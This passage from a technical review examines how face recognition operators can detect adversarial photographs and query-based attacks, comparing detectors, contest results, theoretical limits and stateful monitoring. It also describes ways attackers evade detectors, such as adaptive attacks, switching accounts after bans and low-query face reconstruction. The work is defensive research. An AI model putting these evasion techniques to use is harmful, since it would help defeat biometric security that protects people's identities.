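Another design computes two results for the same photograph and checks whether they agree. Feature squeezing, which Mizrahi and colleagues describe among earlier methods, simplifies an image by smoothing it or reducing the number of colour levels, then compares the model's predictions before and after. For embeddings, a natural version of the score is

$$a(x)=\max_k\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x),\,f(g_k(x))\big)\Big]$$

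where each *g*ₖ is one way of changing the picture. If a photograph's embedding has a cosine of 0.97 with that of its smoothed copy, the anomaly score is 0.03. If the cosine drops to 0.80, the score is 0.20. The operator sets the alarm level by making the same changes to genuine photographs. The design needs no attack examples and no second model, but every changed copy takes another pass through the recognition model.

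Goswami and colleagues compared their monitor with a detector based on smoothing and reduced colour levels. That detector was correct for 78% to 88% of images on PaSC and 62% to 81% on MEDS, depending on the distortion. Their monitor did better in every case. The comparison is weak evidence about faint adversarial noise, though, because several of the distortions covered part of the face, such as the eyes, and smoothing cannot reverse that.

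A detector can compare the model with a second recognition model instead of the changed copy, as in the pairing method that Unnervik and colleagues tested on backdoors. That method also learns what is normal from genuine faces, and the operator sets the alarm threshold based on how closely the two models usually agree.

### Purifying the face before matching it

Deb and colleagues built FaceGuard, which has a detector that examines pixels and a purifier that tries to remove the attack. They train both together with a generator that keeps producing new attacks.

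The generator takes a genuine photograph *x* and a list of random numbers *z*, and adds a perturbation *G*(*x*, *z*). Its training lowers the similarity between the original and altered faces, keeps the change small and makes the result look realistic. A further term rewards variety:

$$L_{\text{div}}=-\frac{\|G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\|_1}{\|z_1-z_2\|_1}$$

This loss falls when two different lists of random numbers produce very different perturbations of the same face, so the detector cannot succeed by learning one pattern.

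On AdvFaces, the most damaging of the six attacks, the detector was 99.8% accurate in the full system and 95.4% accurate without the variety term. When the researchers finished training the generator before training the detector on its output, accuracy fell to 52%, so the detector seems to need the changing attacks that a generator produces while it is still learning. The generator does not train against the detector itself. When the researchers made it do so, the detector did no better than chance.

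In use, FaceGuard sends a photograph with a detector score of 0.5 or less straight to the recognition model. If the score is higher, the purifier estimates the perturbation and subtracts it:

$$x_{\text{pur}}=x-P(x)$$

The recognition model then receives the purified face. Kilany and Mahfouz contrast this with defences that clean every photograph, which can damage unaltered ones. The results support the distinction. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, FaceGuard raised the share of attacked genuine pairs that matched from 34% to 77%, while the share for unaltered pairs fell only from 99.82% to 99.81%. With five earlier purifiers, 94% to 98% of unaltered pairs matched, and at most 61% of attacked pairs did.

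The detector flagged 28 of 9,164 genuine photographs, or 0.3%, often because of an extreme pose. A false alarm does little harm when the system then purifies and matches the face. The detector missed 46 of 54,984 attacks, 44 of them warped faces. It was far more reliable than the purifier, since more than a fifth of attacked pairs still failed to match after purification. At a staffed gate, an operator might do better to ask for another photograph after an alarm. That is not possible in a watch-list search, so an imperfect purifier is more useful there. All six attacks aimed at dodging, and the paper does not show whether purifying an impersonator's photograph would recover the attacker's own identity.

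### Several designs on the same photographs

Deb and colleagues also tested earlier detectors on the same LFW photographs, with equal numbers of genuine and attacked faces and an alarm level of 0.5. The earlier detectors trained on all six attacks, using a separate collection of people. FaceGuard trained on none of the six. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each detector labelled correctly, with a 2020 detector by Agarwal and colleagues representing methods that transform the image. (The paper prints an average of 87.0% for that detector, but its six results average 82.3%.)

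| Detector | What it examines | PGD | AdvFaces | GFLM (warping) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Pixels | 97.9 | 92.7 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Transformed image | 95.4 | 74.3 | 51.7 | 82.3 |
| Goswami and colleagues | Distances from layer averages | 91.3 | 76.5 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| Massoli and colleagues, LSTM | Trajectory through the layers | 76.4 | 75.4 | 53.8 | 70.1 |
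| FaceGuard | Pixels | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

The two detectors that examine only pixels did best, and the two that use the recognition model's internal values did worst. Deb and colleagues conclude that those values mainly represent the person's identity and contain little that separates attacked faces from genuine ones.

The conclusion may be too strong. Accuracy at one fixed threshold is not comparable with an AUC, and a better threshold might have improved some of the scores. The attacks also aimed at dodging, which the trajectory detector had already handled poorly in its developers' own tests. The comparison comes from the developers of the winning system, who used the other teams' published code and changed only the training data. Still, it tested the trajectory detector on new people, which earlier tests had not done, and an average of 70% is poor against attacks the detector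 had trained on.

### What each design needs

The designs place different demands on an operator, and accuracy is only one reason to choose among them.

| Design | Attack examples for training | Data about the person | Extra models | Extra work for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel classifier | Yes | None | Detector | One pass through the detector |
| Pixel classifier with artificial noise | No | None | Detector | One pass through the detector |
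| Distances from layer averages | Yes | None | Small classifier | One distance per layer |
| Trajectory through the layers | Yes | Several photographs of each person | Small classifier | 16 distances per person |
| Difference between probe and reference | No | One trusted photograph | Small anomaly model | One subtraction and a small calculation |
| Image against changed copies | No | None | None | One recognition pass per copy |
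| Agreement between two models | No | None | Second recognition model | One pass through the second model |
| FaceGuard | No, it generates its own | None | Detector and purifier | One detector pass, plus purification after an alarm |

For a bank that checks customers against their enrolment photographs, the difference between probe and reference is the signal that needs the least extra computation, since the system has already computed both embeddings. This difference is harder to use for a watch list, because it is unclear which reference belongs to the passer-by. A pixel classifier works in both settings, and the computation it needs depends on its size. FaceGuard's detector has four convolutional layers, whereas CLIP is a large model that has to process every photograph in full, no matter how few parameters the developers trained.

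The designs rely on different traces, so an operator could run several together, but the false alarms would add up. Five independent detectors that each flag 1% of genuine photographs would together flag 4.9%. To keep the total near 1%, the operator would have to set each detector to flag only about 0.2%. Under the normal-curve assumption used earlier, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 would then catch about 51% of attacks on its own, down from 72%. The extra detectors are worth running only if they catch enough of the attacks that the first one now misses.

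## Do detectors catch new attacks and informed attackers?

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from developers who tested their own detectors on attacks they chose. An operator also needs to know how well a detector works against attacks it wasn't trained on and against attackers who have studied it.

### A contest with outside judges

The best recent evidence on new attacks comes from a contest that the company Youverse and the University of Coimbra organised for the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) in September 2025. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results. Every team received the same training photographs from CelebA and LFW, some unaltered and some altered by ten attacks, including the basic iterative method, Carlini-Wagner and several variants of the fast gradient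 sign method (FGSM). The organisers used a public ArcFace model as the surrogate.

They then ran the entries on a private collection of good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications, which they had attacked with four methods. The paper ranks five entries from four teams.

| Entry | Attacks missed | Genuine photographs flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 (winner) | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
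| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

The winning detector, PerturbationNet, is a small network that examines only pixels. Its filters cover a few pixels at a time, some of them with gaps in between, so that they pick up fine noise over a wider area. BioLab trained it to name the attack, with one class for genuine photographs and one for each of the ten methods. The anomaly score is the sum of the ten attack probabilities:

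$$a(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}p_k(x)$$

Scoring a photograph by the sum of its attack probabilities may help detect unfamiliar attacks. If a photograph gets a probability of 0.07 for each of ten known attacks and 0.30 for genuine, no single attack is likely, but the score is 0.70.

BioLab-1 is the same network trained for a different length of time and with a different alarm level. It ranked photographs almost as well as the winner but flagged one in six genuine photographs. Team-Roma used a standard network and gave it extra versions of each photograph, including a greyscale copy and copies with different amounts of JPEG compression.

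### How new were the test attacks?

Tremoço and colleagues call the four test methods unseen in one passage but count three unseen attacks in another. Three is correct, because PI-FGSM, which adds noise in small patches, is on both the training and test lists. SI-FGSM is new, but it belongs to the same family as several training attacks and differs mainly in averaging the gradient over scaled copies of the image. The other two methods are conspicuous image corruptions that need no recognition model. One overlays a grid of black lines, and the other alters the most significant bits of the pixel values. The contest did not include faces from an image generator, reconstructed faces or printed patches.

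The familiar attacks were also the most numerous. The private collection held 44,000 dodging attacks from the four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks from only PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM. If each method had an equal share and the detection test kept these proportions, PI-FGSM made up about 46% of the attacks and the grid about 4%. The published AUCs are consistent with these proportions.

The grid was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's AUC on it was 0.77, while BioLab and Polish Samurai both scored above 0.93. On most of the other attacks, the best detectors scored close to 1. Tremoço and colleagues attribute Team-Roma's high miss rate to the grid, but grids made up only about 4% of all attacks, so missing every one would explain at most about half of that rate. The winner missed so few attacks in total that it must have caught at least 95% of the grids. It therefore generalised to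 a pattern absent from its training, although a person would easily notice that pattern.

Other detectors, such as the 2017 pixel classifier that Deb and colleagues retested, also do best on attacks that resemble their training data. Zhang and colleagues' CLIP detector was least accurate, at 94.5%, when trained only on the fast gradient sign method and tested on TIPIM, another gradient-based attack. Together with the macro-F1 score of 84.4%, that accuracy implies that the detector missed about 6% of the TIPIM images.

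### Recognising faces under the same attacks

A separate track of the contest was for recognition models that keep working under attack. The score was (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate). Team-Roma won with 0.51, from an equal error rate of 26% and an attack success rate of 31%. It blurred each photograph slightly before passing it to FaceNet. The blur worked well against SI-FGSM, which succeeded in 14% of dodging attempts and 6% of impersonation attempts. It did little against the altered bits, which succeeded in 82% of attempts, or the grid, which succeeded in 71%.

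This result provides little evidence about commercial systems, because the entries were weak recognition models, with equal error rates of 4% to 39% even on unaltered photographs. Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) nevertheless presented it as a defeat for biometric systems.

Because the impersonation rates were low, many of the attacks that detectors caught in the detection track would probably not have fooled a recognition model. The paper gives no separate miss rate for attacks that would have fooled one.

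### Masks and generated faces

A larger contest in 2025 tested detectors on attacks that differed more from those in their training data. *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 of the 137 teams reached the final. The training set contained printed photographs, screens, edited faces and adversarial perturbations. The test set contained 3D masks and faces from image generators, according to the protocol in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 0.144% for the winner and 32.81% for the last finalist, and five of the 12 finalists were above 25%. The DINOv2 detector from Feng's group came seventh, with 11.07%.

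The test attacks were less new to some teams than the protocol intended. The runner-up, at 0.178%, had made its own training examples with PuLID, ConsistentID and InstantID, three of the generators behind the test images. The third-place team grouped the whole test set into clusters before labelling it, which an operator who handles one visitor at a time cannot do. The winner, which used neither shortcut, passed ordinary pictures through an image-reconstruction network to teach its detector the textures that generators leave.

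The contest's training data included all the adversarial perturbations, so the results provide no evidence about detecting new ones. They do show that detectors trained on the same attacks can differ enormously in how well they detect unfamiliar attacks of other kinds.

### A million comparisons

Judging by the published F1 scores, about a third of the photographs in the IJCB detection test were attacks. The share would be far lower in real use. Suppose ten out of a million comparisons are attacks, a number chosen only for illustration. The winning detector would catch all ten, after rounding, and raise about 34,700 false alarms. Team-Roma's detector would catch nine and raise about 4,300.

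If π is the share of comparisons that are attacks, *D* the share of attacks the detector catches and α the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

That comes to about one alarm in 3,500 for the winner and one in 470 for Team-Roma. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend roughly 1,160 hours on the winner's alarms and 140 on Team-Roma's. After hundreds of false alarms in a row, they might well stop looking closely.

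The burden of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If the system only asks for another photograph, a false alarm rate of 3.47% means a delay for about one honest person in 29. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but errors on the two photographs are unlikely to be independent, because whatever made the first look odd, such as the lighting or the camera, is usually still there for the second. The rule would therefore probably leave more false alarms than the 1,200 or so per million honest people expected if the errors were independent.

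The winner's alarm level was also far too sensitive for this use, and a stricter one would do better. Under the normal-curve assumption used earlier, an AUC of 0.9995 implies a miss rate of 0.23% at the winner's alarm level, close to the 0.19% it achieved. The table applies the same assumption to stricter levels.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million | Attacks missed | Caught out of ten |
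|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47% (measured) | 34,700 | 0.19% | 10.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% | 9.4 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% | 8.3 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 35% | 6.5 |

The lower rows are optimistic guesses. They depend on the few genuine photographs with the highest anomaly scores, which a normal curve models poorly. A handful of unusual but genuine photographs in every thousand would invalidate the estimate. The rows also assume the contest's mix of attacks. For an unfamiliar attack with an AUC of 0.93, the same calculation gives a miss rate of over 98% at ten false alarms per million.

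### Why the AUC hides the problem

The AUC is the detector's average catch rate over every possible false alarm rate, from zero to 100%:

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 D(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

where *D*(α) is the share of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of α. An operator might tolerate rates up to 0.1%. That range is a thousandth of the whole, so it can add at most 0.001 to the AUC. The rest comes from settings that nobody would use.

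Two very different detectors can therefore have an AUC of 0.9995. One catches 99.95% of attacks with no false alarms, while the other catches none until its false alarm rate reaches 0.05%, and then catches all of them. For a border agency with ten attacks in a million comparisons, the first would be excellent, but the second would catch nothing unless the agency accepted about 500 false alarms.

Reports would be more useful if they gave the miss rate for each attack at a fixed, very low false alarm rate. Researchers in neighbouring fields have begun to do something similar. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) judges detectors of harmful prompts to language models at false alarm rates of 5% and 1%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its alarm threshold to target a 2% false alarm rate on unaltered images, then tests the detector on unseen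 attacks.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high by the standards of face recognition. If ten in every million comparisons were attacks, a detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 300,000 genuine photographs with no false alarms. Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard on fewer than 10,000 genuine photographs.

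### Attackers who know the detector

Both contests fixed their attacks in advance. Tremoço and colleagues hoped to encourage defences against adaptive attackers, who know the detector and design attacks to evade it, but their own attacks targeted a recognition model, not the contest entries. Researchers who knew how a detector worked have repeatedly defeated published designs. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

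There seem to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of adversarial-face detectors against adaptive attackers. The nearest recent evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) left a classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it to check its answers. The copy's training included images designed to fool both networks. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the copy assigns to the classifier's answer. If the classifier labels a picture as a cat and the copy assigns "cat" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9.

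The researchers then attacked the classifier and detector with full knowledge of both networks, and counted only attacks that fooled the classifier. The table shows the average of three training runs. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain everyday objects and animals, and SVHN contains house numbers. The detector was trained on PGD attacks that limited the change to each pixel, but not on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limited the overall size of the change.

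| Images | Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.79 | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.65 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | PGD | 0.81 | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 0.72 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 0.80 | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.88 | 47.2% | 62.0% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, this detector caught less than a third of the adaptive PGD attacks, although it had been trained for them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that it still did substantially better than four simpler detectors against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On SVHN, it caught fewer than one in 60 Carlini-Wagner attacks at the same false alarm rate, despite an AUC of 0.72, which might suggest a weak but usable detector.

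The figures do not apply directly to faces, because the detector needs a fixed list of classes, which a face recognition system does not have for new people, and the pictures are small. But there is no obvious reason faces should be easier.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging an altered photograph is closer in difficulty to recognising the person in it than it seems.

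The theorem concerns a detector that either labels an image or raises an alarm. The detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. A classifier without an alarm has to label every altered version correctly. Let *R* be the share of images on which a system is not robust. From any detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier for which

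$$R^{\,\varepsilon/2}_{\text{classifier}}\le R^{\,\varepsilon}_{\text{detector}}$$

A detector that is robust at some distance can be turned into a classifier that is at least as robust at half that distance.

Suppose a detector is robust when each pixel value changes by at most 8 levels, and an attacker changes a photograph of Anna by at most 4. If the detector accepts the altered photograph, the classifier uses its label. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because Anna's original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the detector's robustness guarantees that the label is "Anna". Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can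 correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The search is too slow for the classifier to be of practical use. If pixel values are restricted to whole levels, each of the 37,632 values in a typical face image has up to nine options, and the number of candidates can have nearly 36,000 digits. The classifier can still be used to check claims about detectors. Current methods do not seem to gain much robustness from extra computing time, so a claim is suspect if it implies a classifier far more robust than expected, even a slow one.

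Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. The claims for one CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy against attacks of a given size, when the best classifier had 30% accuracy against attacks of that size. It is more likely that most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks than that they had made breakthroughs without noticing. The check needs either an error rate or a miss rate and a false alarm rate measured at the same setting, so Tramèr could get no useful bound from papers that gave only an AUC.

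### What the theorem means for face verification

The theorem applies to verification because verification can be treated as classification with two labels, match and no match, where the attacker may alter the probe but not the template. Suppose a developer claims a combined error of 1% against every possible change of up to 8 levels, counting false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary recognition errors. The claim would imply a slow verifier that is correct on 99% of pairs under changes of up to 4 levels. The adversarially trained face models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2020 misclassified 9% of pairs even without an attack. Newer models may do better, but the claim would still need very strong evidence.

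The high scores of FaceGuard and the IJCB winner are consistent with the theorem because they were measured on specific attacks, not on every possible change. The theorem also does not rule out robust detection. It allows a detector to cover twice the distance that a classifier can, and the best defences with mathematical guarantees come close to that ratio. In Tramèr's comparison, a classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4 levels, and a detector on 37% for changes of up to 8.

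The theorem also does not cover several attacks on face recognition. It requires a proper measure of distance between images, and patch size is not one. Suppose two photographs show the same face, one with a small patch on the forehead and the other with a small patch on the chin. Each differs from the bare face by one small patch, but a single patch covering the difference between them would have to span most of the face. The theorem also does not cover a face reconstructed from similarity scores, because that is not a slightly altered photograph of the attacker. Finally, it applies only to detectors that evaluate each image separately, so it sets no limit on a monitor that uses data from earlier attempts.

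### The defenders' reply

In adaptive tests, the attacker has a copy of the detector and can try images on it in private until one passes. Kilany and Mahfouz consider white-box access unrealistic, and add that designers can train their models on the best-known white-box attacks. An operator can keep the detector secret even if the recognition model is public. An attacker without a copy has to submit an image to find out whether it passes, and risks an alarm each time.

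Keeping a detector secret protects it less if the attacker can build a similar one. The IJCB organisers released their training data and attack software to help defenders, but an attacker could use both to train a substitute detector. Attacks transfer between recognition models, and attacks that evade one detector may also evade another, but there seem to be no published measurements of this for faces.

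Defenders also argue that a detector is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, even when it does not stop them all. *SpaNN* (2025), which describes a detector for printed patches that hide people from object-detection software, provides some support from another field. When the researchers tuned a patch to avoid the detector as well, its success against the object-detection software fell faster than the share of patches the detector caught. The attacker therefore had trouble making a patch that both worked and went unnoticed. The result covers one kind of adaptive attack, and a better one might produce such a patch.

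An attacker impersonating someone must match that person's face template while keeping the anomaly score low. It takes experiments to find out how much these two requirements limit the attacker.

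## What shows up across many attempts?

An attacker with no copy of the recognition model or the detector has to experiment on the live system, where the operator can record every query. One altered photograph may look ordinary, but 5,000 slightly different versions submitted in an afternoon stand out. Stateful detection stores these queries and searches them for signs of an attack in progress, so it can raise an alarm before the attacker has a photograph that works.

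### Comparing each photograph with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Most later designs have the parts listed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). A feature extractor reduces each query to a compact fingerprint, and a store holds the earlier fingerprints. If a new fingerprint is too similar to any stored one, the system responds, for example by rejecting the query or closing the account.

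The system that Chen and colleagues built keeps each user's recent queries for a limited time. A neural network *E* turns every image into a short vector. For a new image *x*, the system finds the *k* nearest earlier images *q*₁ to *q*ₖ and averages the distances:

$$\bar d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(q_i)\|$$

A low average means the user has sent several near-copies, so the system raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if those images arrived in random order. They trained *E* to give similar vectors to an image and a slightly rotated copy of it, because even a small rotation changes many pixel values.

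The fingerprint used to detect near-copies has to represent the photograph itself rather than the person in it. The embedding that a face recognition system already computes would work poorly for this because it places all photographs of one person close together, so a customer who logs in every morning would look like an attacker sending near-copies.

Searching a large store by distance is also slow. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replaced the distances with matching hashes. Their software rounds pixel values to steps of 50 levels, so that 103 and 104 become the same. It then writes all the values in one long row and slides a window along it, 20 or 50 values wide depending on the images. A one-way function turns each window, together with a secret value, into a number called a hash, from which nobody can practically recover the pixels. The software sorts the hashes and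 keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint *S*(*x*). It flags a new image *x* if any stored image *y* shares more than half of them:

$$|S(x)\cap S(y)|>25$$

A face image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,583 windows of 50 values. If an attacker's next query moves 100 scattered values into a different step, at most 5,000 windows (13%) change, because each value belongs to at most 50 windows. Around 40 of the 50 hashes should still match.

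Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image classifiers, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The table shows results for small images (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet).

| Attack | Attacker receives | CIFAR-10: queries flagged | CIFAR-10: queries to first alarm | ImageNet: queries flagged | ImageNet: queries to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, score version | Scores | 98.4% | 2 | 97.6% | 3 |
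| ECO | Scores | 99.6% | 2 | 99.9% | 2 |
| NES, label version | Labels | 98.4% | 2 | 95.2% | 6 |
| HSJA | Labels | 96.4% | 6 | 98.3% | 7 |
| Boundary | Labels | 68.8% | 28 | 94.9% | 48 |

When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same tests, the 2019 method flagged less than 2% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, because it clears its record after each alarm and relies on closing the attacker's account. Between 78% and 100% of attackers who kept querying after an alarm succeeded.

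None of these tests involved face recognition, where genuine traffic is more repetitive. A camera may send several frames of one traveller, and people the system rejects often try again seconds later in the same light. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) warns that similarity-based detectors may flag harmless series of images, such as security camera stills. A stricter similarity rule would reduce these false alarms but miss more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* considers this trade-off fundamental to the approach. In later tests, stateful defences, including *Blacklight*, were also often unreliable against attackers who knew about them.

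### The angle between successive changes

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at how each query differs from the one before. For three successive images, they compute the two changes and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\delta_i=x_i-x_{i-1},\qquad DS_i=\cos(\delta_{i-1},\,\delta_i)$$

Many black-box attacks estimate the gradient by adding different random noise to the same image and comparing the outputs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise patterns *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ of length 1 are almost at right angles to one another. The image itself cancels out of the changes, which leaves

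$$\cos(u_2-u_1,\;u_3-u_2)\approx\frac{-\|u_2\|^2}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=-0.5$$

HSJA follows this pattern. NES adds and then subtracts each noise pattern, which gives −0.71 instead. An attack produces a narrow peak in these values. The average alone does not reveal it, because three unrelated photographs also give about −0.5 on average, though with a wide spread. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* reports an average of −0.49 for genuine CIFAR-10 images, with a variance of 0.148 (a standard deviation of 0.39).

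The detector collects the last 256 values in a histogram, and a small neural network classifies it. The network was trained on real attacks, but its examples of genuine queries were artificial values drawn from normal distributions. It detected at least 99.42% of queries from each of six attacks, and all queries from two attacks it wasn't trained on. In a separate test on two attacks, it detected at least 99.4% using histograms built from only 16 queries.

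Park and colleagues used faces only as harmless traffic, in pictures of heads cut from Hollywood films, and did not test a face recognition model. The detector raised no false alarms when the pictures varied, but it flagged 17.99% of them when they came from successive, very similar frames. *Blacklight* flagged 25.47% of the same frames. Both rates are too high for an operator that processes video.

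A busy service also receives photographs from many people at once, so other people's photographs arrive between one attacker's queries. The supplement proposes sorting the photographs first. The software shrinks each one to 32 by 32 pixels, keeps only the edges, and groups it with earlier photographs that have similar edges. In a preliminary test with two attacks running in parallel, the detection rate was still over 99%. Sorting may work less well on faces, because alignment puts everybody's eyes, nose and mouth in the same place.

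### Why 100 unrelated faces leave no such trail

Hill climbing reconstructs a face by repeatedly changing an image to raise its similarity score. The steps must be small because the attacker can tell whether a change helped only if the rest of the image stayed much the same. Such attacks can take tens of thousands of queries, all variations on a slowly changing face. Kim and colleagues write that these attacks leave detectable traces, but the papers they cite, *Blacklight* and *Mind the Gap*, tested ordinary image classifiers. The conclusion probably applies to faces too. However, some face attacks vary whole patterns, such as eigenfaces, instead of adding pixel noise, so the angles between their changes could be different.

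In the 100-query attack, the attacker chooses all the query faces in advance rather than building them step by step. The faces have embeddings nearly at right angles to one another, so the recognition model represents them much as it would 100 unrelated people. Their fingerprints should have little in common, and the changes from one to the next should vary about as widely as in genuine traffic. No one seems to have published a test of a stateful detector on such a set.

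The attack may leave other traces. Kim and colleagues generated the query faces with the same network that later reconstructs the victim's face, so a detector for generated images might flag them individually. If the attacker reuses the same query faces against a second victim, a store that covers all accounts would already contain every picture. The attack's correction step also compares each query face with the other 99. But the attacker may run those comparisons through their own account with a commercial service, where the bank or agency under attack has no record of them.

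### Counting attempts

The 100 queries all target one template, so an operator can detect the attack by counting. Suppose that a system has 500,000 people enrolled and compares each template twice a day on average, which makes a million comparisons. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a template receives at least *n* in a day is

$$P(X\ge n)=\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!}$$

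An alarm at ten attempts would flag about 23 templates a day by chance, while one at 15 would flag about one every 17 months. An attacker who makes 100 attempts in a day would trigger either alarm. Real attempts come in bursts, because someone standing in bad light may try a dozen times in a minute, so the operator would need a limit higher than 15, but it could still be well below 100.

A genuine user who keeps failing usually scores a little below the threshold, while an attacker submitting unrelated faces mostly scores near zero. A hundred scores near zero followed by one very high score would be hard to explain as innocent use.

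A face recognition system that returns only a yes or a no can look for attempts that score close to the threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* describes an equivalent check for classifiers, which flags accounts that send many images whose two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities. If genuine face recognition scores have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, only 1.6% fall within 0.01 of a threshold of 0.52. An attacker who repeatedly halves the gap between an accepted and a rejected face will produce scores in that range far more often.

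No single way of grouping the attempts reveals every attack.

| Attempts grouped by | What stands out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 100 faces tried on one person, even from 100 accounts | One master face tried once on each of thousands of people |
| Account or device | One master face tried on thousands of people | 100 accounts that each make one attempt |
| Whole service | A campaign that makes up several percent of traffic | 100 hostile queries in a day |

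Account counts are the weakest of these on their own, because attackers can open more accounts. In the 2022 version of *Blacklight*, Li and colleagues give the example of an attacker who switched accounts after each ban and got answers to 322 of 328 queries. *Blacklight* therefore compares queries across all accounts.

A rate limit restricts attempts whether or not they are hostile. At ten attempts per template per day, a hill-climbing attack of 20,000 queries would take more than five years, and the 6,100-query attack using yes-or-no answers would take about 20 months. The 100-query attack would take ten days. Kim and colleagues chose such a small number partly because commercial services limit queries and charge for them.

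Locking a template after ten failures in a row would hinder an attacker more, because ten scores give an estimate with a typical cosine of only 0.14 under the √(*k*/*d*) rule. A better choice of query faces would raise the cosine, but at Amazon's threshold of 99 the attack by Kim and colleagues rarely succeeded with fewer than about 50 queries. But a lock also lets anyone shut out a genuine user by failing on purpose. There seem to be no published measurements of how well per-template counts or locks detect attacks on face recognition.

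### A hundred queries among a million

Operators can also watch the whole distribution of scores for drift, a change from its usual shape. A simple measure sorts the day's scores into bins and compares the share in each bin, *p_b*, with its share on a normal day, *q_b*:

$$D=\frac12\sum_b|p_b-q_b|$$

*D* is 0 if the two histograms are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a million comparisons, 100 hostile queries make up 0.01%, so they can change *D* by at most 0.0001. With 100 equally full bins, each bin holds about 10,000 scores and varies by about 100 from chance alone. This gives a typical *D* of 0.0056 between two ordinary days, which is more than 50 times the largest effect the attack could have.

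Monitoring only the low scores can still miss an attack. If 1% of comparisons involve an honest mistake, such as a traveller picking up a spouse's passport, about 10,000 scores a day fall near zero, and 100 more from an attack would be within the usual variation. Averaging the embeddings also hides the attack, because chance can move the average of a million embeddings by up to about 0.001 from day to day, while 100 hostile ones can move it by at most 0.0002.

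The same 100 queries are 50 times the normal daily count for the victim's template. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in PRADA, a detector that compares the distribution of an account's queries with a normal one. When they pooled the queries from all accounts, its accuracy fell sharply, because each new query had little effect on the distribution.

### When the whole distribution moves

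Drift monitoring is better suited to changes that affect everybody, such as a replaced model or a different way of cropping photographs, and it is very sensitive to these. Suppose a new camera lowers genuine scores by 0.02 on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 10,000 scores normally varies by about 0.001. The drop is 20 times that and would show within hours at a busy airport.

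Nobody has attacked the system in this case, and most large shifts probably don't come from attacks either. Winter light, a software update or a wave of customers with old passports could all move the scores. If a bank expands into another country, its model, trained mostly on Caucasian faces, may place the new customers' embeddings closer together, so that strangers score higher against one another. The operator should not dismiss this drift, even though no attack caused it, because it would raise the false match rate.

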